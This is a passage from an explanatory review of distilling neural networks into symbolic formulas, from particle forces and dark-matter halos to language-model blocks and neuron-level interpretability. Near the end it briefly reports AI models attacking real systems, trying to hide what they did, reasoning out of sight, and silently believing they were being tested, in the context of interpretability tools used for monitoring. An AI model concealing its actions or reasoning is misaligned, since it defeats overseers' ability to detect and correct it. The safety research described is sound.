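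accelerationᵢ = node(vᵢ, Σⱼ message(vᵢ, vⱼ))

Here vᵢ stands for the properties of particle i. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, since a particle's acceleration is found by computing the force from each neighbour, adding up the forces and dividing by the particle's mass. But the training data contain only accelerations, so the network has to learn the messages without being shown them.

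Splitting the law into two functions makes the search much smaller. Suppose there are N = 10⁹ candidate formulas for each function. A search for the whole law would have to cover every pair of formulas, or N² = 10¹⁸ combinations. Once the network has learned the two functions, each has its own recorded inputs and outputs, so they can be searched separately, which takes only 2N, or two billion, candidates. Each search also has fewer variables. With 100 particles and six properties each, the whole law has 600 inputs, but the message function has only 12.

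The messages may still not be forces, because a list of 100 numbers can encode the same information in many ways and the node function can learn to decode any of them. Cranmer and colleagues therefore limited the messages. In the "bottleneck" version, a message has one number per spatial dimension. In the L1 version it has 100, but a penalty on their absolute values pushes most of them to zero.

A short argument shows why a bottleneck should produce forces. Ignore mass, and suppose that the network predicts the total force on a particle perfectly, however many neighbours it has. If one neighbour alone sends the message m₁ and exerts the force F₁, then node(m₁) = F₁, and likewise node(m₂) = F₂ for another. When both are present, the forces add up, so

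node(m₁ + m₂) = F₁ + F₂ = node(m₁) + node(m₂)

This makes the node function linear in the messages. If a message has as many numbers as the force has components, and the node function loses no information, we can invert the function. Each number in the message must then be a weighted sum of the force's components.

In a two-dimensional simulation of springs, for example, the search returned a formula that rounds to

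(0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r)

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between two particles and r is the direct distance. A spring with a natural length of 1 pulls in proportion to Δx(1 − 1/r) horizontally and Δy(1 − 1/r) vertically, so the formula is a mixture of the two.

The table covers four force laws, each in two and three dimensions.

| Version | Match between messages and forces (R²) | Laws recovered | Prediction error, 2D springs |
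|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 100 numbers | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0 of 8 | 0.047 |
| Bottleneck | 0.95 to 1.00 | 8 of 8 | 0.046 |
| L1 penalty | 0.98 to 1.00 in six cases, below 0.01 in two | 6 of 8 | 0.045 |

All three versions predicted the springs about equally well, so nobody could have told from the predictions that the standard network's messages weren't forces. The L1 version failed on electric charges in both two and three dimensions, but a variant that learned energies instead of forces recovered the correct law.

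Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment in two dimensions, again with four forces, and looked for a formula for each of the two most important numbers in a message. The bottleneck gave the right form in all eight cases, and the standard network did so in four. Their own version, which starts with 100 numbers and gradually removes those that vary least, also succeeded in all eight, although some formulas had small extra constants or covered only one direction. They say this method doesn't require knowing the number of dimensions beforehand, but in these tests the removal stopped at two, the right number.

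They also noticed that the formulas for attraction and repulsion between masses left out the mass of the particle receiving the message. Suppose a particle of mass 3 exerts a force of 6 on a particle of mass 2, which accelerates at 3. The message could be the force, 6, which the node function halves, or the acceleration, 3, which the node function passes on unchanged. Both give the same predictions, so training does not favor one over the other. A formula can therefore describe part of the network correctly and still differ from the textbook law.

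In *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, Seabourne and Cicirello (2026) also used a network with separate parts, training it on a real industrial robot with six joints. One part learns the robot's inertia and potential energy, and the other learns friction and similar losses. The second part always gives zero force when the robot is still, but gravity pulls even on a motionless arm, so the network can't represent gravity as friction. They then turned the parts into formulas with a method based on SINDy, and report that the formulas stayed highly accurate and ran faster.

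### Inputs and operators

The researchers helped the particle searches by replacing the raw positions with Δx, Δy and r beforehand. Otherwise, the program would have had to build r from four coordinates, which takes 16 nodes each time r appears.

They also had to offer suitable operators. One of the simulated forces was zero at distances below 2 and switched on beyond that. The search found it because the list of operators included IF, which chooses between two values:

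IF(r > 2, 0.15rΔy + 0.19rΔx, 0) − 0.038

Tan and colleagues say that distillation becomes intractable as the number of inputs grows, and that reducing that number isn't enough on its own. An unconstrained network may spread one function over several parts, none of which means much by itself.

### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues knew the force laws in advance, so they also tried a problem without a known answer. They predicted the overdensity of halos, which are clumps of dark matter. A halo's overdensity is the density of matter there minus the average density, divided by the average. The inputs were the masses, positions and velocities of the halo and its neighbours, from a simulation with 215,854 halos.

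With the L1 penalty, only one of the 100 numbers in each message varied noticeably. Searches on the message and node functions gave

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)

eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

where δᵢ is the predicted overdensity of halo i, Mᵢ is its mass, rᵢⱼ is its distance from halo j, and C₁ to C₇ are constants. The average error was 0.088. A formula designed by hand, based on the total mass within a fixed radius, had an error of 0.121.

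Both formulas count mass within a radius, though they look different. In the new formula, the fitted value of C₇ is about 20, so a neighbour's contribution hardly changes up to a certain distance and then falls steeply. Beyond that point, doubling the distance divides the contribution by more than a million. The new formula differs from the older one in fitting the radius to the data and in how it uses the halo's own mass. It also has seven constants instead of three, which makes it more flexible.

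In a second test, they removed the 20 per cent of halos with an overdensity above 1 and started again. The search returned a formula of the same form. The table shows the average errors.

| Model | Halos used in training | Denser halos held out |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The network was more accurate than the formula on the training halos, but its error more than doubled on the denser halos, while the formula's error barely rose. Although this is one split of one simulation, it is good evidence that a distilled formula can predict better than its network outside the training range.

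### How a formula can beat the network it came from

A formula fitted to a network can be more accurate than the network itself. Suppose the true rule is y = 2x and the network has learned 2x + 0.1·sin(40x), which adds a small ripple to the correct line. The formula 2x has three nodes and fits the network closely. Adding the ripple takes seven more nodes and improves the fit only a little, so a search that favours short formulas may well leave it out and recover the true rule.

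Now suppose the network has learned 2.2x. The search will return 2.2x, because this expression is as short as the correct one. Distillation can remove irregular errors, but it tends to copy smooth ones.

There is also a limit on how much a formula can improve. Liang, Tao and Liu (2026), in *Bias Inheritance in Neural-Symbolic Discovery of Constitutive Closures Under Function-Class Mismatch*, state it as an inequality:

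| error(formula) − error(network) | ≤ distance(formula, network)

The formula's error and the network's error are both distances from the true function. If the formula differs from the network by 0.01, its error can be at most 0.01 lower or higher than the network's.

The dark-matter formula differs from its network in two ways. The search simplified the learned functions, and Cranmer and colleagues then refitted the constants to the simulation data instead of the network's outputs, so the formula is partly a direct fit to the data.

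Tan and colleagues found a similar reversal with the Lorenz system, a set of three equations whose solutions are chaotic, which means that tiny differences grow quickly:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − 2.7z

The network's input was ten measurements made by mixing the three hidden variables. A linear layer learned to compress the ten numbers back to three, a small network learned how the three change over time, and another linear step converted the result back to ten. Only the small network was distilled into symbolic form, using addition, subtraction and multiplication.

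The training data came from a single trajectory. On a later stretch of that trajectory, the network had a mean squared error of 8.2, while the formulas had an error of 15.7, or 12.7 after retraining the linear layer. These differences are small, since all three models had an R² above 0.998 there. But on 200 new trajectories with random starting points, both formula versions had much lower errors than the network. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted the training trajectory.

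The formulas predicted better than the network, but they are not the Lorenz equations. The choice of coordinates explains only part of the difference. Two of the formulas contain products of three variables, which a linear change of coordinates can't produce from the Lorenz equations because those never multiply more than two.

### Ten data points and a known equation

A physics-informed neural network can learn from very few measurements because its training error includes a penalty for breaking an equation that the answer must satisfy. Tan and colleagues trained such networks on ten points each for three systems: heat spreading along a rod, a wave on a string and an oscillator that gradually slows down. They then generated 5,000 points from each network and searched for a formula to fit them.

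| System | True solution | Distilled formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | sin(3.142x) · e^(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t) |
| Wave | sin(3.142x) · cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) · cos(2.105t) |
| Oscillator | about e^(−2t) · cos(19.90t − 0.10) | e^(−2.000t) · cos(19.625t) |

The first two are almost exact. The third has the right form, but it misses the small shift of 0.10 and its frequency is 1.4 per cent too low.

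For the heat and wave equations, the network also had to estimate an unknown constant in each. It estimated 0.196 for the rate at which heat spreads and 0.666 for the speed of the wave. The formulas imply 0.201 and 0.670, which are closer to the true values of 0.200 and 0.670.

The researchers supplied the governing equation, and the search found its solution, which physicists already know for all three systems. The results therefore don't show that distillation can discover a law from ten points. The researchers also compared the physics-informed network only with an ordinary network. Running the search directly on the ten points would have been a useful third comparison, because it might find formulas this short from ten exact measurements without any network.

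### Good predictions without the law

The graph network's design included a component for forces. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a network without one. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and used PySR to search for a formula for the size of this force from the two masses and the distance. The correct formula is proportional to m₁m₂/r². They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. Another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

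A symbolic search always returns a formula, so a strange one may mean only that no short expression fits the network's outputs. PySR did not cause the strange formulas here, since the same procedure recovered Newton's law for every sample when the researchers gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities. The transformer had learned to predict orbits in a way that didn't transfer to predicting forces.

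Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *From Kepler to Newton*. The transformer had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring positions. It learned which positions were close together only roughly, so a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in its internal representation. The researchers instead trained transformers on ordinary numbers, and added noise to the past positions so that the networks learned to tolerate their own small errors.

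How many past positions the network could see turned out to matter as well. For short time steps, Newton's mechanics gives

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given only the last two positions therefore has to compute something like the acceleration. A network given 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. Liu and colleagues tested how well weighted sums of the network's internal values could reproduce each of these, the force and the shape of the ellipse.

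| Positions visible | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions made more accurate predictions, but it seems to rely more on geometry than on forces. Newton's law could still have high fidelity to both networks if someone distilled their predictions into it. This test shows that a quantity can be read from a network's internal values, but not that the network uses it. Liu and colleagues also did not extract any formulas.

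Restricting a network can thus make it easier to distil but worse at predicting. With a different design, Vafa and colleagues' transformer might have learned forces. They cite earlier work in which a graph network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravity from orbits, although its designers already knew most of the answer.

### Networks too irregular to copy

Most tables of data don't come with a physical theory that suggests how to divide up a network, so researchers usually distil the whole network into a formula. These formulas often predict poorly. In *Teaching the Teacher*, Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026) call the network the teacher and the formula the student. They argue that the student predicts poorly because an ordinary teacher's output can rise and fall sharply between nearby inputs, which a short formula can't follow.

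Their remedy is to train a smoother teacher, by minimising

average squared error + λ × average squared slope

This is the Jacobian penalty, and λ sets how much smoothness counts. A second version, the Lipschitz penalty, penalises large weights in each layer, which limits how fast the output can change anywhere, including where there are no data. It also takes less computation.

Dhar and colleagues tested both penalties on 20 data sets, with 50 trials on each. Compared with training the teacher without a penalty, the Jacobian penalty raised the students' R² by 0.053 on average and the Lipschitz penalty raised it by 0.036. Both helped on every data set. Three data sets account for more than half of the Jacobian penalty's total gain, so its median gain was lower, at about 0.03.

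Even with the Jacobian penalty, 14 of the 20 students still had an R² below 0.5. This may be partly because the search used only the four arithmetic operators and ran for only ten generations.

Making the teacher smoother can also make it less accurate. On the California Housing data, one setting of the Jacobian penalty cut the average slope from 34.9 to 0.39, but the teacher's R² fell from 0.77 to 0.56. Dhar and colleagues point out that this is still better than the 0.43 of a formula fitted directly to the data. But the teacher is a network that people can't read, so the relevant comparison is between the direct formula and the student. Dhar and colleagues report that students of smoother teachers did better than direct formulas in a test with PySR, but only on this one data set.

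### Errors that pass into the formula

A smooth teacher can be smoothly wrong, like the network that learned 2.2x. Liang and colleagues studied this with simulations of a substance that spreads and reacts. Its concentration u changes according to

∂u/∂t = ∂/∂x( D(u) · ∂u/∂x ) + R(u)

where D(u) is how easily the substance spreads at concentration u and R(u) is how fast the reaction produces or consumes it. The form of the equation is known, and the task is to find D and R. A network learned the two curves from the simulations, and a second step replaced each curve with a short formula. For comparison, the researchers also fitted polynomials directly to the data.

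The true D and R were polynomials in one case and contained exponentials in another, where no polynomial could be exactly right. The table gives the errors for clean data.

| True functions | Method | Error in D | Error in R | Error in predicted concentrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | Direct polynomial fit | 0.8% | 3.1% | 0.08% |
| Polynomials | Network | 6.9% | 31.3% | 0.48% |
| Polynomials | Formula from network | 6.9% | 31.3% | 0.47% |
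| Exponentials | Direct polynomial fit | 5.2% | 8.7% | 0.27% |
| Exponentials | Network | 4.8% | 44.0% | 0.32% |
| Exponentials | Formula from network | 4.8% | 44.0% | 0.32% |

The formulas reproduced the network's errors almost exactly. In the exponential case, the formula for R differed from the network's curve by about 0.02 per cent, so by the inequality above its error could not have been much smaller than the network's. When Liang and colleagues used PySR, a stronger search method, for the second step, the formulas' errors were still between 99.6 and 100 per cent of the network's.

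Someone who checked only the predictions would have missed this problem and trusted both the network and the formula. As the last column shows, the network predicted concentrations to within half a per cent even though its reaction curve was wrong by 31 or 44 per cent. Over a short simulation, an error in R has little time to build up, and errors in D and R can partly cancel out.

The direct polynomial fit had a much smaller error in R than the network even when the true functions were not polynomials, which is where the researchers expected a network to be most useful. The fitting method also mattered, since another way of fitting polynomials to the same data was wrong by 43 per cent. With 5 per cent noise in the data, the network's error in R rose above 200 per cent in every case, and the formulas reproduced this error too.

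### Distil the network or fit the data?

Unless the aim is to explain the network itself, training one first is an extra step that can add errors, so it is useful only if it provides something that a direct search for an expression lacks.

Training a network first helps most clearly when the law involves quantities that nobody measured. The particle data contained accelerations but no individual forces, and the Lorenz data contained ten mixtures of three hidden variables. A network with the right parts estimated the missing quantities, which made the search smaller by reducing the number of inputs. When Cranmer and colleagues ran their search program directly on data from a system of six particles, without a network, it returned a meaningless equation that fitted badly.

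That comparison somewhat favored the graph network, because its design assumed that forces act between pairs of particles and add up, while the direct search had to work without this assumption. A physicist who knows that forces behave this way could simulate only two particles at a time, so that each acceleration comes from a single force, and fit a formula to the results. Real data often don't allow this. For example, nobody can isolate a halo from the other halos around it.

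A network can also help when data are scarce but the governing equation is known, as with the ten-point experiments. It can then produce thousands of points that nearly satisfy the equation, and the search can use these in place of measurements. Without an equation or some other reliable assumption, extra points from a network show only how it fills gaps in the data and add no information about the world.

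A direct fit is the better starting point when there are few inputs, the data are plentiful and the user has a good idea of which terms the formula needs, as in the experiments with spreading and reacting substances. For an ordinary table of data the choice is less clear, because there is little evidence that distillation beats a direct search there. Trying both is quick for small problems. The searches on particle forces, the Lorenz system and the physics-informed networks each took about ten minutes or less on a laptop-class processor. A fair test would give both searches the same operators, size limit and running time, then compare their formulas on measured outcomes that neither the network nor the searches had used.

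## Can expressions stand in for parts of a large language model?

The networks that turned into accurate formulas in the last section had few inputs, or a design that gave each part a separate job. A large language model has neither. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, represents each token as a list of 1,536 numbers. The model alternates attention layers, which pass information between tokens, with 28 feed-forward blocks, which process each token's list separately and add their results to it. Each block has 8,960 units, usually called neurons.

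An exact copy of one block would need 1,536 formulas, each with up to 1,536 variables. The block also handles grammar, computer code and the names of rivers, so the formulas would have to cover many unrelated functions. Some of what a model stores follows no rule, so an exact formula for it would be about as long as a list of the facts, as with the 10,000 birth dates in the third section.

### Replacing feed-forward blocks

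Tan and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, to reduce the 1,536 inputs of each block in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 32 and the 1,536 outputs to eight. They then used 6,000 recorded examples to search for eight formulas, one per reduced output. The formulas replace the block, and a final step turns their eight results back into 1,536 numbers.

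They measured the damage by perplexity, which depends on the probability p that the model gives to each actual token xᵢ, given the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens) )

Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10. The unaltered model had a perplexity of 10.79 on the test text.

Tan and colleagues first replaced each block alone, then several together, starting with those whose replacement had done the least harm. The table compares the formulas with two controls. The PCA control keeps the original block but runs it on the shortened lists. The other control removes the block. Throughput is the number of tokens the model processes per second.

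| Blocks replaced | Perplexity added: formulas | Perplexity added: PCA only | Perplexity added: no block | Throughput gain with formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 | 9.8% |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 | 28.8% |

With one block, shortening the lists reduces performance as much as shortening them and using formulas. Tan and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from the shortening. With seven or more blocks, though, the formulas perform much better than the original blocks do with shortened lists. One possible reason is that the original blocks give erratic outputs for inputs unlike their training data, while the formulas give milder ones.

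The last control, deleting the block, is the most informative. Deletion worsens the result by 0.565, compared with 0.444 for replacing the block with formulas. The formulas therefore preserve only about a fifth of what the block contributes, and this was the block whose replacement did the least harm. Some of that fifth may not be due to the formulas, because turning eight numbers back into 1,536 also restores the block's average output. A version that always returned this average would have been a useful control.

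The first two blocks were much harder to replace. Replacing the first raised perplexity by 107, and PCA alone raised it by 90. Replacing the second raised it by 1,982, and the formulas caused nearly all of that increase, since PCA alone added only 4.8.

Tan and colleagues report that the versions with one to seven blocks replaced are on the Pareto front for speed and perplexity among open models of similar size, but their measurements support this only for up to four blocks. With five replaced, the model has a perplexity of 14.21 and processes 5,302 tokens a second. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, has the same perplexity and processes 6,048. These comparisons are also rough because models split text into tokens differently, which affects perplexity.

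### Can anyone read the eight formulas?

Even if each formula is short, its variables take many weights to calculate. Each of the 32 inputs is a weighted sum of all 1,536 numbers in the token's list, so calculating them all requires 49,152 weights, and converting the outputs back requires another 12,288. That is far fewer than the roughly 41 million parameters in the block, but still far too many for a person to read.

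The bigger difficulty is that the variables have no known meaning. In the formula for a spring, r is a distance, whereas x₇ here is only a position along the direction in which the lists vary seventh most, and it might mix the topic of a text with its grammar. Someone could look for a pattern in passages where x₇ is high, but PCA selects directions for their variance, which gives no reason to expect a simple pattern. A person could work through such a formula without the model being decomposable in Lipton's sense, which requires each variable to have a meaning. Tan and colleagues present the replacement mainly as a way to make models faster and judge it by speed and perplexity.

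### Formulas fitted to a model's arithmetic

Another experiment avoids the problem of too many variables by treating a whole language model as a function of a few numbers. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was asked to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and count the ones in a string of six binary digits. A program extracted the number from each reply, and PySR searched for a formula that gave the same answers as the model.

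For every task except counting, the correct formula was on the Pareto front. But the selection rule always preferred a stranger one. For multiplication it chose

x₁ · ( x₀ + 1 / (1.66 − 31.3·sin(x₀)) )

which is the correct product, x₀x₁, plus a correction. The correction is usually tiny, but it becomes huge when sin(x₀) is close to 0.053. With the constants as printed, three neighbouring products come out as follows.

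| Problem | Correct answer | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 131 × 500 | 65,500 | 65,518 |
| 132 × 500 | 66,000 | about −264,000 |
| 133 × 500 | 66,500 | 66,480 |

The size of the jump depends on digits lost in rounding, but any formula of this shape has such jumps. The sine of a whole number varies irregularly from one number to the next, so a search can use it to fit a few badly wrong answers while leaving the others almost unchanged.

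This may explain why the rule passed over the correct formula. If a model gets 49 of 50 products right and is wrong by 100,000 on the last, the correct formula has an average squared error of 200 million. A formula with a jump in the right place could have a far smaller error, and PySR's default cut-off would then exclude the correct one. *LLM Learned Operations*, a demonstration in SymTorch's documentation, fits addition to just 50 random pairs of numbers, so one odd reply could easily determine which formula is chosen.

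Tan and colleagues read the formulas as evidence of systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. A systematic error would recur on new problems, so asking the model to multiply 132 by many other numbers would test this reading. If most of the answers are right, the formula was fitted to a chance error.

The formula chosen for counting leaves out two of the six digits. Tan and colleagues suggest this may be related to proofs that transformers of limited precision can't count exactly in inputs of arbitrary length. Those proofs don't explain mistakes on six digits, because there are only 64 six-digit binary strings and a model could memorise the answers. A table of the model's 64 replies would also describe its behaviour on this task exactly, without a formula.

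None of these formulas is evidence about the model's mechanism, because the search used only the numbers in the prompts and the numbers extracted from the replies. Even a formula that matched every reply would be evidence only of fidelity. Some replies also included written working, and if the extraction program picked the wrong number from one, the mistake would look like the model's own.

### An algorithm recovered from a small transformer

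Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside the network instead. In an early success, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer does modular addition (*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023). In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Their network's numbers wrapped around at 113 instead of 12.

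The network treats each number as an angle. On the 12-hour clock, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. To add two angles a network needs only products of their sines and cosines, since

cos(x + y) = cos(x)·cos(y) − sin(x)·sin(y)

Each possible answer c then gets a score of roughly

Σ cos( 2πk(a + b − c)/113 )

where the sum runs over a few whole numbers k. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. Using several values of k separates that answer from its neighbours. For k = 1, the number next to the right answer scores 0.998, which is almost a tie, but for k = 42 it scores −0.69.

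The expression (a + b) mod 113 is shorter than the cosine formula and matches the trained network's answers just as well. But the expression would also match any other network that had learned the task, including one that had memorised every sum. The cosine formula is an account of how this particular network gets its answers. Nanda and colleagues supported this account by showing that removing the sine and cosine components it relies on ruined the network's answers, while removing the others did not.

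Larger models seem less tidy. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), earlier studies found that a small share of neurons in language models are essential for arithmetic. Switching them off makes arithmetic much worse but affects many other abilities far less. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes these neurons as a "bag of heuristics", each of which responds to certain patterns in the numbers. For example, if a model has to add 193 and 374, one group of neurons might make answers ending in 7 more likely, and another might do the same for answers between 560 and 570. Together they would pick out 567 without any part of the model adding the two numbers.

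A bag of heuristics would get most problems right and a scattering of others wrong, which fits what Tan and colleagues saw. No single formula would describe it. The account is incomplete, since some neurons that matter for arithmetic matched no heuristic the researchers could recognise. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues instead for a method closer to the clock.

Even networks far smaller than a large language model are difficult to understand fully. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, built by the Alignment Research Center. One family has the simple task of finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest network that the researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 but did not succeed.

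Under their unusually strict standard, an explanation must let someone work out the network's accuracy from its structure, without running it on examples and counting the errors. Researchers have explained larger networks, including the one for modular addition, by a looser standard. But if a network with 432 parameters is too large to explain under the strict standard, a complete explanation of a model with billions is a long way off.

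### What single neurons do

For several years, many researchers thought that individual neurons were the wrong units to study. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activity as a longer list of features that are easier to interpret. These are surrogates too, and can misrepresent the model they imitate. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that their method of tracing such features gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

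Several studies from 2026 return to neurons as the unit of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that explaining a model's behaviour takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata (2026) of the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

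Many apparent mixtures can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a compatible result by another route in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron's output is always the same list of numbers, multiplied by how active the neuron is. They looked at what that list adds to the model's prediction, as well as which texts activate the neuron. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the name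 "John" more likely. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

They also found that a fact rarely depends on one neuron, since making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, which is encouraging for people who want to read a model. But having so many parts makes each fact harder to describe briefly.

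Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how much a description of a neuron can predict. They had AI agents describe neurons in a 35-billion-parameter model. Given a description, another model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. That test is fairly easy, because the alternatives were random texts, mostly unrelated to the neuron's function. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

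So a good description of one neuron still misses about a quarter of its effect, even where the neuron is most active and easiest to describe. Nobody knows how such errors would add up if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once. It is also unclear how far the findings extend beyond open models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post by testingthewaters (2026), notes that the leading companies don't publish their designs.

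### Readable in parts, but not short

If these results hold up, we could understand each part of a model and still have no compact description of the whole. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 250,880 neurons in its feed-forward blocks. Describing each one in ten words would take about 2.5 million words, or about 170 hours of reading, and would still leave out the attention layers and how the neurons affect one another.

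An account of a single prediction can be much shorter than one of the whole model. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. But the weakly activated neurons differ from one text to the next, so an account of the whole model can't leave them out.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully, by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

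The reasons for the change of plan are partly practical. Lindsey says that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text may miss problems. He also says that investigators need to find out why models have attacked real systems or tried to hide what they did. Each of these questions concerns one kind of behaviour, so a partial account of the model may be enough to answer it. Lindsey adds that a complete account has proved difficult. The change of plan doesn't show that a complete account is impossible, and the neuron studies, published weeks before, suggest that the parts may be easier to understand than the team once assumed.

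One of the newer tools produces sentences instead of formulas. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another's internal activity and a third to reconstruct that activity from the description. The descriptions helped Anthropic notice that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Training rewards a description only for allowing an accurate reconstruction, whether or not the description is true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey's team now uses tools of this kind to monitor its models but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

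## Can people understand the expressions that are found?

Anyone with a pocket calculator can work out the output of a ten-node formula, but they may still not know what the formula means or where it will fail.

The 2025 edition of SRBench has a second track that compares formulas with known science. Aldeia and colleagues ran their 25 methods on 12 small data sets from physics and astronomy, most of which have an accepted law. For each data set, they printed the formula closest to the law in size and R². Because this comparison ignores the formula's form, the printed formula may look nothing like the law.

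### A formula for six planets

One data set gives the distances of six planets from the sun and the times they take to orbit it. Kepler's third law says that the period grows as the 3/2 power of the distance. With the period T in years and the distance a in astronomical units (AU, the Earth's distance from the sun), this is T = a^1.5, which has three nodes. The closest formula in the benchmark has ten nodes and an R² of 1.00:

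T = 1.98·tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78

Aldeia and colleagues standardised T and a by subtracting each variable's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Since tanh never exceeds 1, the formula never exceeds 1.98 + 0.78 = 2.76, while the true period grows without limit. If we standardise modern values for the six planets together, the ceiling is about 37 years. The table uses the same standardisation to convert the formula's outputs back to years. The data set doesn't include Uranus or Neptune.

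| Planet | Distance (AU) | True period (years) | Formula (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.39 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 11.9 | 13.0 |
| Saturn | 9.5 | 29.5 | 28.9 |
| Uranus | 19.2 | 84.0 | 36.6 |
| Neptune | 30.1 | 164.8 | 36.8 |

The formula also gives Mercury a negative period. R² over the six planets is still 0.99, because Saturn accounts for most of the variation in the periods.

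The lower half of the tanh curve bends upwards, much as Kepler's law does, so it can approximate the law over a limited range. The formula also has four adjustable constants, and holding out a quarter of six planets leaves only four or five for training. Many curves with four constants could pass close to so few points.

Standardising the data turns Kepler's law into (0.69a + 0.63)^1.5 − 0.71, which few readers would recognise. This expression has nine nodes, one fewer than the tanh formula in the same units, and apart from rounding it is correct at any distance. But its constants depend on which planets are in the data.

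The tanh formula does have one advantage over a neural network with the same fault. Someone who knows that tanh levels off can find the ceiling by adding two numbers. That is much harder with the 29-node formula for a set of supernova measurements, which Aldeia prints in full:

(sin(0.2x·e^(−x)) − 0.04)·(x + 0.72·sin(5.46x + 0.76) − 0.16) − sin(x + 0.18)

Its R² is also 1.00, but it is hard to tell from the formula whether the output rises or falls as x grows. Since x is the only input, a graph would be easier to read.

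Only one method, ITEA, recovered any of the first-principles equations. It found Leavitt's law, which relates the brightness of certain pulsating stars to the logarithm of their period. Aldeia notes that small formulas got perfect scores on 7 of the 12 problems and sees this as a sign that they fit noise. Noise probably doesn't explain the Kepler formula, since astronomers knew these distances and periods accurately. That dataset has only six points, which are too few to single out the law.

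### What a node count leaves out

*SRBench++* (de França, Virgolin and colleagues, 2024) points out that f(x) + h(x)·g(x) can be easier to reason about than f(g(h(x))), even though it has eight nodes and the nested expression has four. A reader can consider f(x) separately in the longer expression, whereas in the nested one every function changes the input to the next. The benchmark's formula for the light that hydrogen emits contains e^(0.1·e^(1.73n₁ − 1.31n₂)), an exponential inside another. Rydberg's accepted law uses only squares, reciprocals and a subtraction.

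Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Complexity*, compare two formulas that both have 20 nodes, with R² scores of 0.984 and 0.980. The second is a sum of familiar terms:

9.3 + 0.37e^(0.98x) + 0.63x − x² + 5cos(x)

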